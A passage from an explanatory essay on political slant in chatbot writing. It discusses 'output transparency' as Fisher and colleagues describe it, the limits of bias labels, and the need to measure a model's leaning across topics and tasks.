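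The gap between a model's answers and its writing would also close if its answers accurately described its slant, though the slant itself would remain. Before writing the leaflets, the chatbot could warn the landlord that its writing tends to favour rent control and that he should check whether his case is as strong as it could be.

Fisher and colleagues call this *output transparency*. It gives users useful text and lets them judge it for themselves, but it gives up equal treatment. The landlord would still get the worse leaflet and have to fix it. Fisher and colleagues also point out that labeling biased content doesn't remove its influence. An openly stated opinion can also influence people, as in Potter and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbots were told to share their "own subjective thoughts".

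The warning would help only if it were correct. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model could examine its own answers for bias, but warn that this might amplify the bias instead. A single label would be too simple for models whose leaning changes with the task, the language and the user's apparent politics. A developer's own label can also mislead, as the Washington Post found when it tested Arya, Gab's supposedly conservative chatbot. To describe a model's slant accurately, a developer would need to measure it on many topics and tasks, which would provide much of the data needed to reduce the slant through training.
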